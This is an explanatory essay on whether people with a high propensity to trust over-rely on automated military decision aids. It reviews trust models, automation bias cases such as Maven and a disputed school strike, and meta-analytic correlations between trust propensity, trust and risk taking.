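# Trust Propensity and Over-Reliance on Automated Military Systems

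## What trust, trust propensity and over-reliance mean

Trust propensity is a person's stable tendency to rely on others, which exists before the person learns anything about a particular party. Psychologists have measured it with questionnaires since at least the 1960s, mostly to explain how people deal with strangers, colleagues and managers. Armed forces give their operators decision aids, which are computer systems that identify, rank or recommend and leave a person to accept or reject the output. These systems make mistakes, and operators sometimes act on the mistakes, perhaps because those operators are trusting people. Rival explanations are that operators stop checking a machine after a long run of correct answers, or that the cause lies in their training, workload and command rules.

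In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a character trait, an expectation about a particular machine, or the act of leaving a job to that machine. Researchers need a separate word for each because the rival explanations differ over these three things.

### From propensity to risk taking

Most of the vocabulary comes from management theory. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control that party. In the paper's model, propensity and perceived trustworthiness lead to trust, which leads to risk taking, meaning behaviour that makes a person vulnerable to the trusted party.

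An operator who has just joined an air-defence battery has a console with an identification aid that labels each aircraft on the radar as friendly, hostile or unknown. The operator has never seen the aid work, so any readiness to accept its labels has to come from propensity. This follows from the model's first proposition, that before information about a party is available, people with a higher propensity trust that party more. Mayer and colleagues expected propensity to vary with upbringing, personality and culture. At one extreme they placed people who keep trusting where most others would agree that trust is unwarranted, and at the other, people who refuse to trust even when circumstances support it. They also thought that propensity could explain only part of trust, because a fixed trait cannot account for why the same person trusts different parties to very different degrees.

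Trustworthiness, meaning the qualities that a person sees in the other party, accounts for this. Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list from earlier theories to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is specific to a domain, so after a month of seeing the aid pick out airliners correctly every time, our operator may still doubt it on low-flying helicopters. Benevolence is the other party's wish to do the person good, apart from any profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person finds acceptable. Benevolence and integrity fit a machine badly. An identification aid has no wishes, and the nearest equivalents are perhaps whether its designers built it to protect the crew and whether it sorts aircraft by rules that the operator knows and accepts. Mayer and colleagues were writing about people at work, and their definition requires a party who appears to act by choice. They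 wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. On a strict reading, our operator may likewise be taking a risk on the aid without trusting it.

Propensity stays in the model beside the three qualities even after the operator has some experience, and it can strengthen their effect. It should matter most when the evidence is mixed. If the aid has been right about two hundred airliners and wrong about two helicopters, a trusting operator and a wary one could see the same record and trust the aid to different degrees.

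Trust creates risk only when the operator acts on it. An operator can be fully willing to depend on the aid and still check every label by radio. Risk taking begins when the operator stops checking, or passes a "hostile" label straight to the launcher crew. Mayer and colleagues proposed that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive in the situation, and act only if the trust is greater. Perceived risk covers everything apart from the operator's opinion of the aid, such as the stakes and the available alternatives. With the same level of trust, an operator might therefore accept a label unchecked during an exercise but telephone for confirmation when the sky is full of airliners. The outcome then feeds back into trust, because a correct label raises the operator's estimate of the aid's ability and a near miss with an airliner lowers it.

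The 1995 paper warns that people can act as if they trust someone when they do not. An employee may cooperate with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm done, which leaves the employee little to fear, or because there is no alternative. This matters a good deal for military evidence, because an operator ordered to follow the aid's labels also has no alternative and looks just like an operator who believes them. Mayer and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to measure trust with a survey and, separately, to measure risk taking by watching what people do. Monitoring the other party counts as a sign that someone is not taking the risk.

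### Reliance, over-reliance and under-reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applied the concept to machines. It defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a person or an automated system, so it no longer needs to be able to choose how it acts. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, whereas the "willingness" in Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition is closer to the intention. The difference seldom matters in practice, because both definitions separate trust from action. People also have a general propensity to trust machines, as they do with other people, and researchers measure it with separate questionnaires.

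Reliance is the act of following a machine's output or leaving a task to it, whether or not that is wise. Lee and See held that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an aid but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, which is why Lee and See objected to treating reliance as if it were trust.

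Over-reliance means relying on a machine more than its accuracy and the consequences of error justify, and under-reliance means relying on it less. Suppose that of every 100 aircraft the aid labels hostile, 95 really are. An operator who fires on all 100 will fire on five that are not. If the aircraft are ten minutes away and a radio check takes one minute, firing without checking is over-reliance, but it may not be if they are thirty seconds away, because there is no time to check. Even an operator who uses a 95 per cent accurate aid sensibly will sometimes follow it into an error, so a bad outcome alone is weak evidence of over-reliance. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities "calibration". Trust that exceeds those capabilities tends to produce over-reliance, and trust that falls short of them tends to produce under-reliance.

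Experimenters usually study over-reliance under the name automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) follows the usual division into two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong guidance, as when an aid labels an airliner hostile and the operator fires. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a drone approaches, the aid gives no warning, and nobody notices. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and See describe, ran aground through an error of omission. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening.

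In a standard example of over-reliance, Patriot missile crews shot down allied aircraft in 2003. The best-known case of under-reliance is probably the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Some researchers call this rejection of machine advice algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues treat it as separate from automation bias, because a person who does not over-rely on a machine may simply be using it well.

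### Decision aids in military use

According to Kahn and colleagues, today's automated aids help staffs identify friendly and enemy forces, route units, allocate supplies and decide which casualties to treat first, although most such systems are still in development. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. Ukraine uses Delta and similar systems to pool battlefield sensor data and draw recommendations from it.

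The main American example is the Maven Smart System. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts search drone footage. It now combines satellite imagery, sensor data and intelligence on enemy forces, and presents a commander with options for a strike. The software company Palantir is now its main contractor. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. It also reports that American combatant commands around the world have since adopted similar systems.

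Public information only partly shows how far the United States depended on Maven in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video released on 11 March that "advanced AI tools" were reducing work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. By then American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that Cooper did not name any system. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. CSET and Kahn and colleagues are more cautious, citing media reports for Maven's role in the war. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

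The pace is less in doubt. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports more than 1,000 targets in the first day and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Brennan also cites a use other than choosing targets, for which the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes.

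On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to nearly 200, including about 120 children. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), several media reports cite US officials confirming American involvement and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. As of 26 November, when the article appeared, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. President Trump has said he does not think the United States was to blame.

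Other reporting suggests human error rather than AI. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the inquiry, who said that an intelligence analyst had remarked on changes at the site in 2019, in a digital tool with no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database, which still listed it as a naval facility. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also bases its conclusion on unnamed sources.

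The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Maven passed on an outdated record, the people who approved the target acted on a machine's wrong output, which would be an error of commission no matter who had failed to update the record. Whether it was also over-reliance depends on what they could have checked and how much time they had. Public information showed a school there, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but Semafor adds that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. The investigation may settle whether this was over-reliance, but it could hardly show whether trusting people make such errors more often than wary ones, because one strike involves only a handful of people. Answering that question requires measuring many operators, and the results are usually correlations.

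### How to read a correlation

A correlation, written *r*, is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures go together. For example, 200 operators might fill in a propensity questionnaire and then work in a simulator where the aid is sometimes wrong, while an experimenter counts the wrong labels each operator accepts. If *r* is 0, fitting a straight line to the questionnaire scores does not help predict the counts. If *r* is 1, the score predicts the count exactly. A negative *r* means that one measure tends to fall as the other rises.

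Values in between are hard to picture, but a simple formula turns them into probabilities. If both measures follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, then someone who is above the median on one is above the median on the other with probability

0.5 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The reason is geometric. One can build the second measure from the first plus independent noise, and plot the first measure against the noise, so that every direction from the centre is equally likely. "Above the median on the first" is then a half-plane, and so is "above the median on the second", turned away from it by an angle of arccos(*r*). The formula gives the share of the first half-plane that the second one covers.

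| Correlation *r* | Chance of being above the median on the second measure, given above the median on the first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 53% |
| 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.30 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 75% |

If trust propensity and the acceptance of wrong labels correlated at 0.30, about 60 of every 100 operators with above-median propensity would accept more wrong labels than the median operator, and about 40 would accept fewer. With no correlation, the split would be 50 and 50. An army that rejected everyone with above-median propensity would reject many operators who accept fewer wrong labels than the median operator.

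Published correlations are often corrected for noise in the questionnaires, which makes them higher than the correlations researchers observed. Questionnaires are noisy because the same person answers a little differently on different days, and this noise weakens any correlation. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from noise. To correct a correlation, researchers divide it by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.80, an observed correlation of 0.24 becomes 0.30. The corrected correlation estimates how strongly the underlying traits and attitudes are related. The observed correlation is a better guide for screening operators, because anyone doing so would have to use the noisy questionnaire itself.

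A meta-analysis combines many studies of the same relation into one average, usually giving larger studies more weight. For example, a correlation of 0.40 in a study of 50 people and one of 0.10 in a study of 450 people have a weighted average of 0.13. Averaging removes much of the chance error but can't correct for what the studies left unmeasured. This limit applies to the 2007 meta-analysis by Colquitt, Scott and LePine, whose samples came from workplaces.

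Correlations also shrink along a chain like the one Mayer and colleagues drew. Suppose, for illustration, that propensity correlates at 0.30 with trust, and trust at 0.50 with risk taking. If propensity affects behaviour only through trust, and both relationships are linear, propensity and risk taking correlate at 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.15. By the formula above, an operator with above-median propensity would have a 55 per cent chance of taking more risk than the median operator.

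## What a meta-analysis of 132 workplace samples found

Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model predicts that propensity raises trust, that trust raises risk taking, and that propensity affects behaviour only by raising trust. Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007) tested these predictions in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, a meta-analysis of the studies available by then. They studied trust between people, mainly trust in leaders and coworkers, so how far their results apply to machines is a separate question.

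### Choosing and sorting the studies

The researchers searched PsycINFO and Web of Science, two databases of research literature, for the keyword "trust". They also collected recent conference papers and searched Google for unpublished manuscripts, which helps because journal editors tend to prefer strong results. Studies were eligible if they measured trust, trustworthiness or trust propensity among adults in a task-focused setting, which included some laboratory tasks as well as workplaces.

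The search found 249 articles that related one of these measures to some cause or consequence. The authors then dropped articles that reported only group-level data or gave neither a plain correlation nor the figures needed to calculate one. These and some other exclusions left 119 articles with 132 independent samples. Judging by their titles, at least two of the articles concerned soldiers, and both were about soldiers' relations with their superiors.

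Researchers often use different names for the same concept, so two authors sorted each study's measures into common categories, and the third settled disagreements. They classed "expertise" and "competence" as ability, "loyalty" and "perceived support" as benevolence, and "promise keeping" and "procedural justice" as integrity. Propensity covered any measure of a general tendency to trust others. The usual questionnaires were Rotter's 1967 interpersonal trust scale, Rosenberg's 1956 faith-in-people scale, the trust items of a standard personality inventory, and Mayer and Davis's 1999 scale.

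Trust itself was harder to isolate. Researchers have measured it by asking people what they expect from a particular superior or colleague, whether they would hand over a critical task without being able to monitor it, or simply how much they trust the person. Colquitt and colleagues accepted all of these measures, but left several popular questionnaires out of the trust category because they also cover the other party's competence or honesty. Including them would have made trust and trustworthiness look more closely related than they are, since the same opinion would have counted toward both.

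The risk-taking category covered choices such as delegating an important task, sharing information openly, avoiding monitoring, rejecting safeguards, and deferring to the other party. At an air-defence console, an operator who stops checking the aid's labels by radio is avoiding monitoring, and one who accepts a label against their own reading of the radar is deferring to it. Sharing information openly has no close counterpart there.

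The risk-taking category includes both sensible and foolish risks. A manager who delegates a report to a colleague counts as taking a risk whether or not the colleague is competent. A correlation with risk taking is therefore evidence about reliance in general, not about over-reliance. The authors considered risk taking mostly useful, because in many jobs no contract or rule protects people who have to depend on one another.

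### The correlations

Colquitt and colleagues took weighted averages of the studies' correlations and corrected them for measurement error, using the average reliability when a study did not report its own. The table shows the corrected correlations, with the number of samples and people for each.

| | Correlation with trust | Samples; people | Correlation with risk taking | Samples; people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
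| Ability | 0.67 | 18; 3,885 | 0.38 | 7; 1,420 |
| Benevolence | 0.63 | 20; 3,326 | 0.32 | 5; 675 |
| Integrity | 0.62 | 35; 7,284 | 0.38 | 7; 1,307 |
| Trust propensity | 0.27 | 10; 1,514 | 0.15 | 8; 1,460 |
| Trust | – | – | 0.42 | 13; 1,384 |

Propensity has the lowest figure in both columns. Its correlation with trust is less than half that of any of the three qualities people see in the other party. A person's trust in a particular manager correlates far more strongly with their opinion of that manager than with their opinion of people in general.

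In a linear model, propensity accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in risk taking (the correlation of 0.15, squared), while trust accounts for about 18 per cent. By the arcsine formula, a person above the median in propensity has about a 55 per cent chance of being above the median in risk taking. For someone above the median in trust, the chance is about 64 per cent.

The uncorrected correlations, which matter more for screening operators, are lower. Propensity correlated with trust at 0.20 instead of 0.27, and trust with risk taking at 0.34 instead of 0.42. The meta-analysis gives only the corrected correlation between propensity and risk taking. If noise weakened that correlation by a similar proportion, the uncorrected figure would be about 0.12, which gives a chance of 54 per cent.

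The averages also hide real differences between studies. Chance and questionnaire noise account for 59 per cent of the variation among the ten correlations between propensity and trust. By the meta-analysis's rule of thumb, a figure under 75 per cent suggests that the relation itself changes from one setting to another. It may depend on who is being trusted. Propensity correlated at 0.37 with trust in coworkers (4 samples, 622 people) but at 0.21 with trust in leaders (5 samples, 633 people). The confidence intervals overlap, so this difference may be due to chance.

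The link between trust and risk taking varied much more, and chance and noise explained only a quarter of the differences. If the underlying correlations follow a bell curve, the reported spread would put four-fifths of them between about 0.14 and 0.70. Some of this variation may come from the questionnaires. When researchers asked people directly how much they trusted someone, the answers correlated with risk taking at only 0.20 (3 samples, 409 people). Answers to questions about willingness to be vulnerable correlated at 0.39, though this comes from just 2 samples with 369 people. The figure of 64 per cent is therefore an average across situations where trust mattered a great deal and others where it hardly mattered.

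### Tracing the route from propensity to risk taking

The correlation of 0.27 between propensity and trust may arise because trusting people depend on others more readily, whatever they think of them. Or trusting people may just think better of others, in which case anyone with the same good opinion would trust just as much. To separate these possibilities, Colquitt and colleagues used a structural equation model, a set of regressions fitted jointly to a table of correlations. Each arrow in the model has a path coefficient, which is the expected change in one measure, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation and the other causes in the same regression stay fixed.

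No single study had measured everything in the model, so the authors assembled the table of correlations from different groups of studies. They ran the significance tests as if the whole table came from 1,204 people, the harmonic mean of the sample sizes for the individual correlations. A harmonic mean is closer to the small values than an ordinary average is, which makes the tests more cautious.

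The path coefficients to trust were 0.39 from ability, 0.26 from benevolence, 0.15 from integrity and 0.12 from propensity. If two employees think equally well of their manager on the first three qualities, but one is average in propensity and the other is a standard deviation above average, the model predicts that the second employee's trust will be about an eighth of a standard deviation higher. This difference is small, but it supports Mayer and colleagues' view that propensity still affects trust after people have formed an opinion of the other party.

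The path from trust to risk taking was 0.25, so the indirect effect of propensity on risk taking through trust is 0.12 × 0.25, or 0.03. If that were the only connection between propensity and risk taking, a person above the median in propensity would have a 51 per cent chance of being above the median in risk taking.

Multiplying the plain correlations instead (0.27 × 0.42) gives 0.11, which is too high for this route because both correlations include the influence of perceived trustworthiness. Employees who see their manager as able and honest trust the manager more and also delegate more, and some of that delegation is linked directly to the manager's perceived ability rather than to trust. The path coefficients remove this overlap.

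Propensity could also affect risk taking without changing trust. The meta-analysis reports separate links of this kind for ability (0.12) and integrity (0.15), but not for propensity. Solving its table of correlations for the missing link gives about 0.02. Adding the 0.03 that passes through trust brings propensity's total effect on risk taking to about 0.05 when people's opinions of the other party stay fixed.

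Colquitt and colleagues also used the model to test the prediction that propensity and trustworthiness affect behaviour only through trust, which statisticians call full mediation. They fitted one version in which every effect had to pass through trust, and another that added 16 direct paths from propensity and the three qualities of trustworthiness to risk taking and three kinds of job performance. The first version fitted acceptably, but the second fitted clearly better, reducing chi-squared, a measure of the mismatch between model and data, from 306 to 121. Mediation is therefore partial, meaning that some of the effects bypass trust. Propensity affects job performance directly but has almost no direct effect on risk taking.

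### Propensity and job performance

Task performance means doing one's assigned work well, as measured by output or ratings. Citizenship behaviour is helpful conduct beyond one's duties, such as assisting a colleague or speaking up about a problem. Counterproductive behaviour includes lateness, absence, threats and disregard of safety procedures. The table below shows the direct paths, estimated with trust and the three qualities in the same regression.

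| | Propensity: correlation (samples; people) | Propensity: path | Trust: correlation (samples; people) | Trust: path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.14 (11; 1,678) | 0.07 | 0.33 (27; 4,882) | 0.38 |
| Citizenship behaviour | 0.16 (8; 1,322) | 0.10 | 0.27 (19; 4,050) | 0.11 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | −0.28 (4; 536) | −0.19 | −0.33 (10; 2,088) | −0.25 |

Propensity and trust have direct paths of almost the same strength to citizenship behaviour. Of the behaviours in the meta-analysis, propensity is most strongly linked to misconduct, and that link is negative. Colquitt and colleagues explain these links with Rotter's suggestion that trusting people are themselves more trustworthy. Earlier studies had found that people with high propensity scores cheat less, help more and comply more. On this account, the questionnaires measure a cooperative and law-abiding character as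 well as a readiness to depend on others.

That complicates the idea that trusting operators are careless. If a unit's procedure requires a radio check before firing, a trusting operator might be more likely to make it, out of respect for the procedure. The evidence is thin, since the misconduct figure comes from only four samples and combines safety violations with lateness and threats. Still, it goes against the worry that started this inquiry.

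The authors also tested emotional attachment to the organisation as a second intermediate step alongside trust. Stronger attachment was linked to substantially less misconduct, with a path of −0.39, but it did little to explain the role of propensity, whose own path to attachment was only 0.05.

### Could propensity matter more than this?

One objection to holding opinions of the other party fixed is that people may think well of a manager because they are trusting. Govier, a philosopher whom Colquitt and colleagues cite, had argued that propensity filters how people interpret what others do. If a trusting employee sees a missed deadline as bad luck and a wary one sees it as a breach of trust, then comparing only employees with equal opinions removes much of propensity's effect.

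The data allow for this. Propensity correlated at 0.15 with perceived ability (5 samples, 782 people), 0.20 with benevolence (9 samples, 1,688 people) and 0.29 with integrity (10 samples, 1,368 people). The authors note that if one redraws the model so that propensity shapes these perceptions, it gains significant indirect effects on trust. Their published figures are enough to work out how large the effects would be. Each one is the link from propensity to a perception multiplied by the path from that perception to trust:

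0.12 + (0.15 × 0.39) + (0.20 × 0.26) + (0.29 × 0.15) ≈ 0.27

The first term is the direct path, and the other three add up to about 0.15. On this reading, more than half of propensity's effect on trust comes from judging others more favorably. The same calculation for risk taking splits its correlation of 0.15 with propensity into about 0.05 with perceptions held fixed and about 0.10 through perceptions.

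Accepting the objection therefore triples the estimated effect of propensity on risk taking, but cannot raise it further, because the redrawn model only reassigns an existing correlation. Even if propensity caused every favourable opinion that goes with it, its total effect would be 0.15, unless some other influence works in the opposite direction and masks part of it.

The true effect may well be lower, because the causation could also run backwards. Baer, Matta and colleagues (2018) argue that propensity is partly a passing state, activated from day to day by how coworkers treat people. In *A Trait-State Model of Trust Propensity*, van der Werff, Freeney and colleagues (2019) found both stable and changeable components in two studies, one of new accountants at a large firm, surveyed on their first day, after three months and after a year, and one of mothers returning from maternity leave.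 If a fair manager can raise both an employee's faith in people and the employee's opinion of the manager, the two scores will correlate even though propensity did not produce the opinion.

Another argument for a larger role is that propensity may matter more early in a relationship. Mayer and colleagues expected it to matter most before people know anything about the other party, but many of the employees in these samples were rating managers and colleagues they already knew. The meta-analysis does not separate new relationships from old ones. According to van der Werff and colleagues, the few studies that look more closely suggest that propensity matters more at the beginning of a relationship and with unfamiliar people. One of these, Gill, Boies and colleagues' *Antecedents Of Trust* (2005), connects propensity with the intention to trust when information about the other party is ambiguous.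 The argument is reasonable for trust, but it is less clear whether it also holds for what people do.

In *The effect of propensity to trust and perceptions of trustworthiness*, Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues (2017) reported an experiment on behaviour between near-strangers, led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They recruited 189 members of the public to play an investment game for real money. Participants first answered questions from the Mayer and Davis questionnaire, such as whether most experts are truthful about the limits of their knowledge, and then met a partner for no more than five minutes.

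In each of five rounds, one player acted as banker and chose a small, medium or large loan, between 1 and 13 dollars. The partner promised a return, ran through a virtual maze collecting cash boxes that could multiply or shrink the loan, and then decided how much to give back. The banker saw how much the partner returned but not how much the partner had earned, so the banker could not be sure whether a poor return was due to cheating or a bad run. An operator who sees a machine's output but not how the machine produced it is in a similar position.

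The researchers analysed how long bankers kept to a given size of loan while the partner was keeping promises. This was related to the bankers' ratings of the partner's trustworthiness, but had no detectable relation to their propensity to trust. The ratings had an advantage, because bankers first gave them after the first round, when they had already seen some money come back, whereas they filled in the propensity questionnaire beforehand. With 189 people, a simple test would also fail to detect a correlation of 0.12 more than half the time. The null result for propensity is therefore good evidence against a large effect on behaviour, but it is about as consistent with a small effect as with no effect.

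Alarcon and Jessup (2023), in *Propensity to trust and risk aversion*, came closer to testing the idea of a filter. They followed both perceptions and risk-taking behaviour over time, and found that propensity was related to how trustworthy people initially thought the other party was, but not to the risks they took. However, the expected effect of propensity on risk-taking through perceived trustworthiness is only 0.10, which would be easy to miss.

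A later and much larger meta-analysis gives little reason to revise the 2007 figures upwards. In *How and why humans trust*, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023) combined 338 works on trust between people. Propensity correlated at 0.22 with the perceived trustworthiness of another person (10 samples) and at 0.18 with trust in a supervisor (7 samples). Hancock and colleagues do not describe any correction for questionnaire noise, so these figures are best compared with the uncorrected ones from 2007, 0.20 for trust in general and 0.15 for trust in leaders. The results agree closely, though the two analyses probably share some studies. Hancock and colleagues had expected a strong influence and were surprised to find such a weak one. They suggest that experience with another person overrides people's initial inclination.

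### Weak points in the evidence

Colquitt and colleagues warn that many of their correlations may be too high because the same person supplied both measures. Someone who is in a good mood, or who likes to give agreeable answers, may report both trusting the boss and behaving well. For job performance, they could check this by comparing self-ratings with ratings by others. Trust correlated at 0.36 with people's own ratings of their task performance and at 0.30 with their supervisors' ratings. For citizenship behaviour, the correlations were 0.31 with self-reports and 0.23 with reports by others. They give no comparison for risk taking. Inflation of about 0.06 would make little difference to a correlation of 0.42 but would account for a large part of a correlation of 0.15.

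Most of the studies measured all their variables at about the same time, so they cannot establish what caused what. The causal directions in the model come from theory. An employee may delegate to a colleague because of trust, or may come to trust the colleague after delegating and seeing the work done well. A single survey would show the same correlation in either case.

The meta-analysis could not test whether propensity strengthens the effect of trustworthiness, as Mayer and colleagues had proposed. That test requires each study to report correlations for the product of the two measures, which few do. This is perhaps the most interesting open question for operators. If propensity matters mainly when an aid's record is mixed, an average over all situations would show a weak link and hide the cases where it is strong.

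*Towards a psychometrically sound and culturally invariant measure of propensity to trust* (2025) reports that existing propensity scales have had problems with reliability and validity, and lack evidence that they work the same way across cultures. The statistical correction deals only with reliability. If a scale partly measures something other than propensity, such as general good nature, the true link with risk taking could be higher or lower than 0.15.

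Some cells of the correlation table are based on very few samples. Only two samples, with 222 people, connect risk taking with counterproductive behaviour, and two, with 345 people, connect it with citizenship behaviour. These gaps do not affect the estimates for propensity and risk taking, which come from other cells, but they make it harder to judge whether the risks were worth taking. Risk taking correlated at 0.28 with task performance, so people who delegated, deferred and stopped monitoring tended to do their jobs somewhat better than those who did not, but that figure comes from only three samples and 455 people.

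## The view that trusting people over-rely on machines

The workplace averages may understate how much disposition matters at an air-defence console, because an operator has no experience with a new identification aid, whereas the employees were rating people they knew. A software update can also make a familiar aid unfamiliar again, since it may change which aircraft the aid misidentifies.

Operators learn slowly when nobody tells them how their decisions turned out. A crew that lets an aircraft pass because the aid labelled it friendly may never find out what it was. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants who got no feedback did not adjust their reliance at all to the quality of the advice. Something other than the machine's quality must then determine how much people rely on it, and one possibility is a general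 readiness to trust.

Time pressure should have a similar effect, because an operator with no time for a radio check can only accept or reject the label. But this supports a link between trust propensity and reliance more than one between trust propensity and over-reliance, because accepting the label may be the right choice when there is no time to check it.

A simple calculation shows how much feedback could matter. Suppose a trusting operator expects the aid to be right 95 per cent of the time and a wary one expects 70 per cent, and both hold these expectations as firmly as if they had already seen 20 cases. If both then average in whatever they observe, the gap between them after *n* known outcomes is

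25 × 20/(20 + *n*) percentage points

After 200 known outcomes, the gap is about 2 points. If the operators handle 200 aircraft but learn the truth about only 10, the gap is still about 17 points.

The formula assumes that both operators interpret the same outcome in the same way. If propensity works as a filter, as Govier argued, they will interpret it differently. Suppose the aid is wrong 20 times in 200, both operators learn of every error, and the trusting one blames freak conditions for half of them. The trusting operator still expects 95 per cent accuracy and the wary one now expects 88, so the gap is three times as large as it would be without the excuses. Colquitt and colleagues also cite the sociologists Lewis and Weigert, who held that trust always involves a "leap" beyond what the evidence warrants. Propensity may determine how far beyond the evidence a person goes.

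### Hoff and Bashir's three layers

In 2015 Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 studies, published between 2002 and 2013, in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal. They sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to accept vulnerability to automation. According to *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025), the review traced this tendency to culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the context, so our operator might rely on the aid more at the end of a long shift. Learned trust comes from experience with earlier systems and the present one.

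Propensity to trust machines belongs to the dispositional layer, but it also affects where learned trust starts. As Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues explain in *Do you still trust me?* (2020), Hoff and Bashir thought that disposition influences learned trust most before a person has used the system. After that, the person can judge the system by its performance. Gibson and colleagues cite evidence that disposition was related to people's opinion of an automated system before they used it, but not after extended exposure. Similarly, when researchers surveyed new employees four times, propensity was related to how ready they were to rely on coworkers at first, but not to how their behaviour changed later.

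This supports the view that a trusting disposition leads to over-reliance in an operator's first weeks with an aid, but weakens it for later use. An operator who has trained with an aid for months should have learned how it behaves, unless the training rarely included its errors.

An experiment by Gibson and colleagues suggests that disposition may still matter after people have seen how a partner behaves. In a version of the maze game that Alarcon and colleagues had used, 49 students lent money to either a person or a small humanoid robot. The partner kept its promises for three rounds, then returned too little in the next two. Students' trust rose by about 0.27 points a round and fell by about 1.06 after the first broken promise, and their dispositional trust predicted how their trust changed. However, the disposition questionnaires asked about people, the sample was small, and this result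 concerns ratings of the partner rather than the sums lent.

Other work suggests that there are stable differences in how people respond to a machine's record. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) cites studies suggesting that prior expectations may explain why the same change in a machine's capabilities greatly alters some people's trust but barely affects other people's. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes a decision tree that used seven traits to predict which pattern a person's trust would follow over time, and was right 70 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common pattern might also do well, depending on how common it is.

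### Measuring propensity to trust machines

Jessup and colleagues published a widely used questionnaire in 2019 with six items, such as "Technology is reliable". People rate how much they agree with each item, and their score is the average. The word "technology" is a problem because it may make one person think of a phone and another of a nuclear power station. Replacing it with "automated agent" narrows the range of things people might have in mind.

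Jessup tested both wordings, along with an older questionnaire on complacency about automation, on 55 people, who then bet money on a robot partner in an investment game. The "automated agent" version was more reliable and was the only one of the three that significantly predicted both how trustworthy people found the robot and how much they bet. An attitude usually predicts behaviour better when the question and the behaviour concern the same thing. Similarly, Gibson and colleagues expected "Most sales people are honest in describing their products" to predict trust in a particular partner better than "Trust others".

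The evidence for the better wording is modest. In a sample of 55, a simple correlation must reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant, so a significant effect is likely to look larger than it is. The wording can also be too specific. An item such as "This identification aid is reliable" would probably predict reliance on the aid very well, but it would measure trust in that aid, which depends only partly on the operator's disposition.

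People's attitude to monitoring automation may matter more for missed errors than their propensity to trust it. In *Automation Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt and colleagues (2019) tested ten new items on 475 online respondents and found two separate attitudes, one towards using automation to ease workload and one towards monitoring it. Both were distinct from propensity to trust, so an operator could trust machines readily and still believe in checking them. Only the attitude to monitoring was significantly related to how complacent people said they would be in hypothetical situations, with a correlation of −0.42.

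### Expecting machines to be perfect

The best-known experiment in favour of the dispositional view is Merritt and Ilgen's *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (2008). They asked 255 students to search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with an automatic screener available to help. Students perceived the screener differently even when its characteristics were the same, and these differences were partly correlated with their personalities. They also asked students the same six questions about trust at different times, and concluded that the answers reflected both what they called dispositional trust, which exists before use, and history-based trust, which develops through use. Extraversion and propensity to trust machines both helped predict when students used the screener.

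Students' perceptions of the screener explained 52 per cent of the variation in trust, beyond what its actual characteristics explained. That can't all be credited to disposition, because perceptions also depend on which images a student happened to get and which errors the student noticed. Someone who already trusts the screener may also describe it more favourably.

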